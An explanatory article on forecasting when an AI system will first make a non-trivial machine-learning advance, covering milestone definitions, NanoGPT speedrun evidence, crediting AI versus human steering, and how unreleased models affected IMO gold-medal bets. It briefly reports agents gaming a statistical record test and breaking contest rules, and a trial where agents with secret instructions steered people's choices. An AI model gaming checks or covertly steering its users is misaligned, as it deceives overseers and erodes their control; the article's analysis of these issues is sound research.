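# Forecasting the first non-trivial machine-learning advance made by an AI system: modal years, medians and unpublished models

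## What is being forecast, and why the answers differ

In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. Today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents all come from it. Human researchers created the field, and in recent years they have used AI systems to help with their work. Forecasters are trying to predict the year in which an AI system will first make a non-trivial advance in machine learning itself.

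A machine-learning advance is a new method, architecture (the design of a model's network), training technique or finding that helps people build AI models or understand them better. "First advance" means the forecast event, the first non-trivial machine-learning advance by an AI system.

Well-informed people answer with different years, partly because they interpret the question differently. They may disagree about what counts as an advance, or about whether secret work inside a company counts, and they may mean different things by the year they name. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, concludes that differing definitions and targets account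 for much of the disagreement among AGI forecasts. Some disagreement would remain under any definition, since people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### What machine-learning research consists of

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster from easy texts first and hard ones later. The researcher writes code that sorts the texts, trains one model on the sorted texts and another on shuffled texts, and measures how well each predicts text not used in training. The researcher must then judge whether any gap between the two models is due to luck and, if it is real, whether it would remain in a model a thousand times larger. If the gap is real and remains at that size, the field has a new training technique.

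*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. The jobs overlap in practice. The report also ranks tasks by how hard they look to automate. Software and hardware engineering look easiest, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally setting the strategy for a whole research program and leading it. Forecasters often call the skill needed for the harder tasks "research taste": setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results.

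In the example of the sorted texts, an AI system that wrote the sorting code on request assisted with the research, because the researcher had the idea and decided what the result meant. If the AI system had proposed the ordering, run the comparison and recognized that the gap was real, most people would say that it made the advance and the researcher supplied the computers. Many actual cases fall between these two. A person may name the problem and leave the AI system to find the method, or an AI system may propose a hundred ideas from which a person picks the one worth testing.

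Toner and colleagues choose not to separate AI that augments researchers from AI that replaces them in part of the work, because real projects mix the two. That is reasonable for their subject, the overall speed of AI development. But a forecaster of the first advance has to make the distinction, because whether the event has happened depends on who deserves the credit. One indicator in their report, the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship, comes close to what such a forecaster needs. First authorship of a machine-learning paper usually goes to whoever did most of the work.

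### The ladder of milestones

The first advance sits on the second of four rungs.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI assists | People use AI systems for parts of the research and make the advances themselves |
| First advance | An AI system makes one non-trivial machine-learning advance |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
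| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI |

AC and SAR come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. The group has defined each in more than one way. *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an AC as an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The exact test is a thought experiment in which such a company today loses all its human coders and gives the AC 5% of its computing power. The company must then move as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. By April 2026, the definition had changed to the employer's choice in the table (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Both definitions compare AI working alone with people working alone, so a company could pass the AC milestone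 while its engineers still added something useful.

SAR adds a requirement for research taste. In the 2025 version, the system's taste must be as good as the company's would be if all its human researchers were as skilled as the best of them. The system may use 1% of the company's computing power to achieve this, and it must also qualify as an AC. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) restates SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Higher levels extend up to superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

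The first advance is a far lower bar than AC or SAR because it requires only one success. An AI system that fails at ninety-nine research projects and succeeds at the hundredth has made a first advance, but no company would dismiss its staff because of that. AC and SAR require competence at everything a whole workforce does, including the dull and awkward parts.

A company with a SAR would have AI systems making advances almost at once, so anyone who gives a SAR a 40% chance of arriving by some year should give the first advance at least about a 40% chance by the same year, and probably a good deal more.

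The relation to AC is looser, because full automation of coding does not require original ideas. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied an earlier scenario, defined a related milestone, the "superhuman coder", by the ability to carry out experiments at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The definition did not include having ideas or setting priorities. In principle, an AC could arrive first and be used to implement human ideas. The order in the table is still more likely, since a narrow system can make an advance on a narrow problem long before any system can take over every coding task in a company.

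Most published dates are for the upper rungs, and a quick reader can easily attach them to the wrong one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its model does not treat coding and research taste as separate skills, so the author takes the date as a prediction for AC or SAR. The date is not an estimate of when an AI system will first contribute something new. The subtitle of Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 update mentions an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, meaning a dramatic speed-up of AI progress driven by AI itself. They forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A reader who remembers only "2027" could mistake it for the year AI starts to do research, and would then place the first advance too late.

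Less ambitious milestones also cause confusion. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". A month later FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gave only a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a milestone that called for an "autonomous" system. The announcement was public, so the doubt was over what "autonomous" required.

### A forecast is a distribution over years

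A careful forecaster who says "2027" is summarizing a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to the event happening in each year and leaves some for "much later" or "never". Two common summaries are the modal year and the median date. The modal year is the year with the highest probability. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The median falls later than the mode when the probabilities decline slowly over distant years, as they usually do for new technology.

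Confusing modal years with medians has already misled newspaper readers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might come to surpass people. Their title named a modal year, and their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. When the group published a new model that December, several newspapers reported a large delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median settings. The group's forecasts had in fact moved later, but part of the reported delay came from the change of statistic. The same four papers also mistook the default display on the model's website, which used Lifland's settings,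 for Kokotajlo's view. Some reports wrongly implied that the group had once been confident of 2027.

Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. Dates based on that assumption will tend to be earlier than dates that allow for intervention.

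### Work that outsiders cannot see

An internal model is an AI model that a developer has built, and may be using, but has not released to the public. An unpublished result is a finding that the developer keeps secret, whether or not the model that made it has been released. A company may therefore publish a discovery made by an internal model, or keep secret one that its staff made with a publicly available model.

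AI companies use new models in their own research before they sell them. Toner and colleagues add that a company whose research depends heavily on its best model has a reason to hold that model back for longer, to stay ahead of competitors. The first advance could then happen months or years before outsiders hear of it. Two forecasters who agree on every fact could therefore give different years if one is predicting when the advance happens and the other when it becomes public.

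### Why people want the date

Unlike an advance in battery chemistry, a machine-learning advance made by an AI system can improve the kind of system that made it. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version that needs no new hardware. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, that workforce produces better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. The loop is fast because a company can put improved software to work almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to design and manufacture. The paper's authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate this work.

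One advance would not start such a loop. Chan and colleagues list several obstacles: good ideas become harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Toner and colleagues describe several futures, all compatible with a first advance. The speed-ups may compound, or they may fade because each further improvement takes too many resources. AI may speed up coding and experiments while the overall pace still depends on the tasks that people must do. Or people may keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI systems cannot yet make.

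A first advance would remove one reason for doubting the loop, which is the belief that AI systems can carry out research but cannot originate any. It would also raise the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce above zero. Many people want to watch this quantity, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report it, among other things. Sarma and colleagues say that the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research.

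These forecasts matter partly because people lose some control over AI research as AI systems take over more of it. People understand less of the work and have less time to react to its results. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal use of AI or do not specify what companies must report.

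### The steps of a forecast

A forecaster has to settle several things before estimating any probability, and the order matters.

1. Define the event. Write down what makes an advance non-trivial and how much of the work the AI system must have done.
2. Set the rule for internal models and unpublished results, and say whether the date is that of the event or of its disclosure. Together with the definition, this rule forms the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when the event has happened.
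3. Check the public record against those criteria. If some published advance already meets them, the question has an answer, and only a stricter version leaves anything to forecast.
4. Find out what internal models have done, as far as company reports, staff and outside evaluators allow.
5. Form a probability distribution over the remaining years.
6. State the forecast with its modal year, its median date, the milestone it belongs to and any conditions attached.
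7. Track it, revising the probabilities as evidence arrives and scoring them once the event has happened or the deadline has passed.

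## Deciding what counts as a non-trivial advance made by AI

Deciding whether an AI system has made a non-trivial advance means judging both whether the result matters enough to count and whether the system deserves the credit for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which proposes a six-level scale of scientific autonomy, recommends reporting autonomy separately from the importance of the discoveries. Forecasters should do the same, because an AI system can work alone for a week and find nothing of interest, or help a person finish an important discovery that was already nearly complete.

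A judge can assess a result by how large and novel it is, whether it holds in larger models and whether other people adopt it. To assign credit, the judge needs to know who chose the question and how much people steered the work.

### The size of the gain

Many advances in machine learning improve a number, such as the time it takes to train a model. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to reduce that time. Contestants train a small language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns) on eight H100 chips. They stop when the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31 times.

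Training involves chance, so the same code gives a slightly different loss on each run, and anyone who runs it often enough will eventually see an apparent improvement. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and tools, guarded against this in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), when it set 18 AI models to work on another track of the contest. Contestants on that track may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and some related settings, and they are scored on the number of training steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times and reach an average loss below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. A method with no real advantage would pass about one time in a thousand. Prime Intellect had tightened its rules after agents in earlier runs exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

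The comparison must also be fair. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that most of the claimed advantages over AdamW, the usual choice, vanished once every optimizer was tuned equally carefully. An agent that tunes only its own method will report a gain that does not exist.

Without a minimum size for an improvement, a judge would have to count a gain of a tenth of a percent, or a lucky run. But it is easy to set the threshold too high. From the speedrun's 19th record, in January 2025, to April 2026, training time fell by 57%, and no single record contributed more than 8%. A threshold of 10% would have excluded every record the human contestants set in that period.

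### Novelty

In April 2026 METR published a study of the speedrun's first 77 records. Its author, with help from an AI coding tool, graded each record by how non-obvious the idea was (depth) and where it came from (provenance).

| Scale | Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new optimizer (record 3) |
| Depth | Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious transfer from another area | Bigram Hash Embedding, which feeds information about pairs of neighboring tokens into each layer (record 62) |
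| Depth | Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size, the amount of text per training step, in three phases (record 46) |
| Depth | Shallow | Simple use of a library, or a changed setting | Upgrading the PyTorch software (record 7) |
| Provenance | Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | Paired Head Attention (record 58) |
| Provenance | Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | A pattern of shortcuts between layers, taken from the U-net design and applied to a language model (record 11) |
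| Provenance | Imported | A technique straight from a paper or library | The Flash Attention 3 library (record 29) |

The contest's official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records, each time alongside a person. All four were set between late 2025 and early 2026. METR graded their depth as shallow to moderate and their provenance as imported or adapted. Two of the agents, Locus and Aster, sped up the low-level code that runs on the chips. Hiverge improved the way training spreads across several chips, among other things. Station changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and had the model start on short pieces of text. It also found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the compiled code ignore one setting.

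These grades are not enough to conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. METR pointed out that four recent human records picked at random would look much the same, and nobody has published how many failed attempts or how much computing power the agents' successes took. The grades are also one researcher's opinion, and another grader might well have moved a record or two between shallow and moderate.

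The study is more informative about the difference between an advance's size and its novelty. Record 12 made training 30% faster, mostly by switching to FlexAttention, which was newly released software. Shallow and moderate records together account for a speed-up of roughly 21 times out of the total of 31. Judging advances by size alone would rank a software upgrade above most of the contest's original ideas, but requiring only novelty would mean accepting every new idea, including those that do nothing useful.

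Agents have since produced much larger gains without much novelty. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs on the optimizer track in May 2026. One reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, by combining and tuning methods that people had already proposed. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline. In the August experiment, which gave agents no internet access, Anthropic's Fable 5 model closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, which was much better by then. Prime Intellect still found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and it could not tell whether the cause was the contest or a limit of the models. The contest rewards small adjustments to a well-studied recipe, so it may not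 be a good place to look for new ideas.

A judge has to decide how much novelty to require. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI research is mostly more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Most of it is engineering, in which researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again. Inventions are rare. Clark's examples are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts, which lets a model use only some of its parts for each input. In May 2026 Clark judged that AI could automate vast stretches of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but could not yet invent radical new ideas. Clark added that AI systems might be able to drive their own development without such ideas, only more slowly.

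METR's "deep" grade seems about right as the minimum for a non-trivial advance, because it excludes routine tuning but includes the kind of idea that makes a respectable paper. Requiring an invention like the transformer would be much stricter than the ordinary meaning of "non-trivial", since hardly any human researcher has ever made an advance that large.

### Whether the gain holds in larger models

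Researchers test ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, but many ideas that help a small model do little for a large one. A judge who doesn't check whether an advance holds up on larger models will therefore count ideas that work only on small ones. In the optimizer comparison, the best alternatives gave only modest speed-ups, which shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Clark mentions a similar case in which a team of Anthropic's agents, working on how to supervise AI systems, beat a human-designed baseline, but the result did not carry over to a production model.

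Some ideas that work on small models also work on large ones. Muon began in the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models, later used it. So a result on a small model should not fail automatically, but it remains a candidate until somebody tries it on a larger model.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Participant 17, a PhD student at Stanford, said that AI would be making "non-trivial contributions to empirical AI research" once an AI researcher proposed a new idea for the next post-training paradigm and verified it at a scale of about 30 billion. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The student's second example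 was a better method of pre-training (the earlier stage) that significantly raises efficiency. The student expected to see such things within one or two years.

Thirty billion parameters is about 240 times the size of the speedrun model. Specifying a parameter count makes the milestone much easier to judge than most, although "new idea" and "significant margin" still need definitions. The same student doubted that the language models of the time could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas. Evidently the student did not think a contribution had to be groundbreaking to be non-trivial. This is another reason to set the novelty requirement below the level of Clark's inventions.

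### Whether others adopt it

Adoption by other researchers is good evidence that a result is useful, because they have nothing to gain from exaggerating what the AI system achieved. If a rival company builds a method into its own models, the method probably works. Without evidence of adoption, a judge may have only the developer's word.

In mid-2026 the speedrun's maintainer reviewed changes that two newer agents had found, and estimated that about 70% of the ideas were worth merging into the contest's code. The maintainer also called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for other models. Acceptance by a single contest is therefore weak evidence of wider value.

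Adoption takes time, though, and depends partly on fashion and publicity. It also leads to disputes about importance. When the annual State of AI Report graded its own forecast of an end-to-end scientific discovery by AI, it gave only partial credit because experts had not broadly agreed that the reported discoveries were significant. A sensible rule would use adoption to confirm an advance but date the advance from its discovery, so a method that an agent finds in March and three laboratories are using by December would count as a March advance.

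### Who chose the question, and who steered

State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* sets a stricter test than any of these. The AI system has to lead the whole process, from forming the hypothesis through the experiments and analysis to the paper. A person may choose the broad domain and provide physical access to equipment, but "cannot quietly supply the central idea". The best evidence would be independent reproduction, validation by experts, or acceptance at a serious scientific venue with the agent's role disclosed. Acceptance at a workshop is not enough. An agent that optimizes a benchmark somebody else defined doesn't qualify either, because it has not chosen a scientific question. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a better way to multiply certain matrices, falls just short for this reason.

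Choosing the question is part of research, so a definition that ignores who chose it can credit an AI with an advance for which a person did the hardest thinking. Someone who tells an agent "the trouble is in how the optimizer treats the last layer" may have supplied most of the discovery, while someone who says "make this model train faster" has supplied almost none of it. A judge should therefore consider how narrow the question was. It would be odd to require that the AI choose its own question, since many human researchers get theirs from a supervisor and still receive credit for the answer.

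Several groups have built scales for how much people steer an AI system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* puts a system at level 3 if it chooses and runs experiments within a fixed question, and at level 4 if it forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes the development of an open AI model for mathematics and search, applies a five-level scale to its own project. The core contributors gave AI agents level 4 for operational work such as running experiments, meaning that the agents planned and carried out the work within goals that people had set. For designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm, the typical rating was level 2 and never above 3. These are one team's self-assessments, but they show why an average over a whole project is the wrong measure. The first advance will probably come from a design task, where this team's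 agents were least independent.

The same caution applies to company-wide figures. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models now lead 26% of the company's AI research and development work, while people still set the higher-level directions. A judge cannot tell from such a percentage who deserves credit for a particular result.

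Steering is hard to measure because a small intervention can matter a great deal. During its May experiment, Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times. Most interventions were checks on progress, but the staff also corrected rule-breaking, told agents to stop fixating on one method, and explained that the goal was to keep beating each new record. Claude discovered one of its most useful ingredients, a variant of Muon, when it looked again at the public proposals after a person restarted it. The person contributed no idea, but without the restart Claude might not have found the variant.

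It is also possible to give people too much credit, because a person who approves every step has not necessarily decided anything. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favor, so counting approvals there would greatly overstate the human share. It is better to ask who proposed the central idea and who chose it over the alternatives. Both matter, because two of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that producing ideas was the easy part for AI systems and telling good ideas from bad ones was the hard part.

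### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a language model with 124 million parameters and asks it to speed up training. Engineers commonly limit how much one update can change a network, which keeps training stable. The agent sets a separate limit for the embedding layer, the table that turns words into numbers. Suppose nobody has tried this before, and it cuts training time by 2%. The agent ran 300 experiments, and the researcher restarted it twice after crashes but made no suggestions.

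If the 2% is an average over enough runs, the gain is real and ordinary for the speedrun. On METR's scales, the idea is adapted and moderate in depth, though a severe grader might call it shallow. Suppose somebody repeats the experiment with a billion parameters and the gain falls to 1%. The result then holds up only in part. The contest accepts the code, and no AI company reports using it. The researcher chose the question, but it was broad, and there was almost no steering.

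| Definition | Does the 2% gain meet it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system receives credit for a speedrun record | Yes, if it beats the current record |
| At least "moderate" on METR's scale | Probably |
| At least "deep" on METR's scale | No, because the agent moved a known trick to a new place |
| Participant 17's milestone | No, because it is not a new post-training idea and nobody has verified it at 30 billion |
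| State of AI Report's end-to-end test | No, because the agent optimized a target that a person had set |
| Invention in Clark's sense | No, this is engineering |

The agent does well on credit but poorly on importance. If the same trick had saved 20% at 30 billion parameters, it would arguably have satisfied Participant 17's second example, a significant gain in pre-training efficiency, and an AI company would have valued it far more than most original ideas. It would still be an adaptation on METR's scale, so a definition based on novelty alone would reject it. This is a good reason to let an exceptionally large gain make up for a modest idea.

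### Strict and loose definitions

The event had happened by early 2026 under the loosest definition in the table, since the speedrun's history already listed four records credited to agents. That date is easy to check but not very informative, because a changed setting can qualify as an advance.

A strict definition would make the date more meaningful but also later, because each added test is another chance for a candidate to fail. If a typical candidate had a 70% chance of passing each of the six tests, and the chances were independent, it would pass all six about 12% of the time. On average, a judge would have to look at eight or nine candidates to find one that qualified, compared with one or two with a single test. In practice the tests overlap, because large gains attract adopters, so the delay would be shorter than if the tests were independent.

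A stricter definition can also change which event is being forecast. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes an open forecast that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. Because this compares whole research teams, it is much closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone than to a first advance.

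Precise wording also has a drawback. A forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed observed that "red lines", limits that should trigger a response from governments or developers, drift further from the danger people care about as they become more concrete. Forecasting questions have the same difficulty. "A speedrun record by an agent" is concrete but misses the point, and replacing it with "a real contribution to the field" would capture the right meaning but invite endless argument about what qualifies.

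A definition between these extremes suits most forecasters best. It could require that an AI system proposed the central idea, selected it and tested it, and that people supplied no more than a broad goal and routine help. An independent group would have to reproduce the result against a well-tuned baseline, using a model of at least a billion parameters if size is relevant. Experts would have to grade the idea "deep" or better, or find the gain exceptionally large. The date of the advance would be the day the system obtained the result, even if the reproduction came a year later.

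## Deciding whether unpublished models and results count

The second part of the resolution criteria, the rule for internal models and unpublished results, can reverse the answer to a question. In July 2025 two AI companies announced the same mathematical achievement with models they had not released. Some forecasting questions about it resolved "yes" and others "no", depending on their rules for unreleased models.

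### The four cases

| | Published result | Secret result |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments, which an outside company ran and wrote up | Hypothetical: a company's staff use a publicly available model to find a better training method and keep it as a trade secret |
| Internal model | OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 | Hypothetical: an internal model improves the training of its successor, and the company tells nobody |

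A released model with a published result is the easiest case to judge, because outsiders can test the result and run the model to see what it does without help.

OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). OpenAI said the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so keeping the model closed does little to reduce the proofs' mathematical value. But outsiders cannot rerun the model to find out how much help it needed or how often it fails. Researchers challenged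 OpenAI over the closed model, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

If a company credited an internal model with a machine-learning advance and published the method, other laboratories could use it to train a model and measure the gain. But they would have to rely on the company's records to learn whether the AI system or a member of staff had proposed the central idea.

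Nobody outside a company can cite a result that is still secret, but some secret results come out within days. In July 2025, Google DeepMind held back the result described below from a Friday until the following Monday because the contest's organizers had asked AI companies to wait. A result found with a released model may be harder to keep secret, since anyone else with the same model could find it too.

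### Capability, announcement and release

A forecasting question can use any of three dates: when a capability exists, when somebody announces it, or when the public can use the model. These dates can be far apart, as shown by the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which high-school students attempt six hard problems over two days, four and a half hours each day.

OpenAI announced on Saturday, July 19, 2025 that a model had reached the gold-medal score on that year's IMO problems, and Google announced the same on Monday. The capability evidently existed by then, but OpenAI called its system an experimental research model and planned no release at that level of mathematics for several months, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. Google planned to give a version to selected testers before its paying subscribers.

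The release date can be much later than the others. Just before the contest, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, expected a publicly available language model to win gold in January 2026 and an open-source AI, which anybody can download and run, to do so in June 2026. Both estimates appear beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). By late November 2025, four months after the two announcements, the estimates had moved to July and August 2026, according to the list of related questions under qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022). The contest takes place once a year, so a model released in the autumn had to wait for the next one.

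The capability date is the hardest to establish, because a system may be able to do something long before anyone asks it to. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the two models solved were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. If so, an AI system might have won gold sooner if an earlier year's problems had been easier. Dating a first advance from the day the system obtained the result avoids much of this difficulty, because the ability to make an advance doesn't count until a system uses it.

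### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-documented dispute over these dates began in November 2021 between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thought sudden jumps more likely. They looked for a prediction on which they disagreed and settled on whether an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

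Christiano first gave an AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold, then raised the figure to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Christiano reassigned the 4% to a harder feat, an AI solving the single hardest problem in one of the contests. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold. They were betting their reputations. Since 16% is twice 8%, a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, enough to double the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's. Without a gold, Christiano would gain much less, because 92% is only about 1.1 times 84%.

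Yudkowsky and Christiano started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. Its rules required the developers to open-source the AI before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction false even if the ability existed, and instead offered 16% on "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's version was that an AI built before the contest would win gold in it. Neither version required a release, but the deadlines differed, and the two never agreed on a single text.

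Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, had a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In the comments, traders argued about what would happen if a company revealed its model late. One asked why the market ran to December, when a model trained after July might have seen the solutions. Another replied that a model built before the contest, and trained only on earlier data, should count even if its developer announced it afterwards. The same trader added that if people saw such an AI as a close precursor to powerful AGI, its developer might keep it secret for longer.

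Other traders on Manifold raised the problem of proof. One asked how the market would resolve if Christiano or Yudkowsky said in December that the ability existed "within the top labs", but that the systems on show might have trained on the answers. Another expected that every model would have learned the 2025 problems by December, and that a company might simply claim to have filtered them out.

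Before the results came in, Christiano posted a detailed rule for conceding. It required a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold, within the contest's time limits. "Built" meant that the software was finished, the computers existed, and somebody had chosen the settings. A company could not run a hundred systems and report only the one that won. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, Christiano would give it the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments, and gradually less after that.

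Christiano also estimated that wording the prediction to allow attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year would have raised the probability from 8% to about 10%. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory because of such a late attempt, the two of them had not been predicting the same event.

In the end nobody had to decide whether a late attempt counted. Google's and OpenAI's models each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025), the contest's coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had not arranged official grading and relied on three former medalists, who had to agree on every score.

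Yudkowsky won the bet on gold under the rule Christiano had posted, and Google's officially graded result would have been enough by itself. It did not matter that neither model was available to the public. Mowshowitz still thought the outcome "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved the sixth. If the two men had kept the Grand Challenge's open-source rule, the July results would not have counted in Yudkowsky's favor.

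A smaller bet avoided the problem. Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, accepted a $500 bet against an AI winning gold. The terms followed Metaculus's question but dropped its open-source condition, so the July results counted whether or not anybody released the models. The person betting on the AI said that a closed system would be preferable. Mowshowitz agreed to adjudicate any dispute.

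### The same event under other rules

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which did not require the model to be released, had resolved "yes" for mathematics by July 22, 2025. A week later, a stricter Manifold question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved "no". Its author had defined "publicly accessible" broadly, to include any model that some people outside the laboratory had been able to run. Access for outside safety testers was enough, but a tool that only Google's staff could use did not count.

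This definition did not prevent an argument. After the contest, researchers got gold-level answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, with elaborate prompts. The market's author rejected the attempt because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. The answers were also public by then, so anyone writing prompts could unintentionally steer the model toward them.

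A third wording, in Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, fell between these. A model counted if the public could use it or a public paper had described it in detail. In August, traders gave a 6% chance that such a model would achieve gold.

Some markets had an openness condition that their titles did not mention. Polymarket, where people bet real money, ran a market on whether "any AI" would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Its rules named two sources for the answer, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and the winner of the AIMO Prize must share its model publicly, according to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*. An unreleased model could therefore win gold without satisfying either source. In the trades listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, "no" cost 99.9 cents for a contract worth a dollar.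 Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on similar sources. Before the contest, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets stood near 30% while Manifold stood near 70%, and guessed that the open-source condition explained the gap. Averaging those prices would have combined forecasts of two different events.

### Questions that depend on an announcement

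A well-known Metaculus question on general AI takes a middle course. It is about when the first such system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists three ways to resolve it. The developers can demonstrate that one system passes every test, they can state credibly and confidently that an existing system could pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day a talk, paper, press release or other public report first describes the system and what it can do.

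Under these rules, an internal model counts once its developer describes it, even if nobody else has access to it. A system finished in 2028 and revealed in 2030 would therefore have a date of 2030. The rules also allow a credible statement in place of a demonstration. That is reasonable for a broad milestone with defined tests, but it would be too lenient for a first advance, because a company could declare that its AI had discovered something important without describing the discovery.

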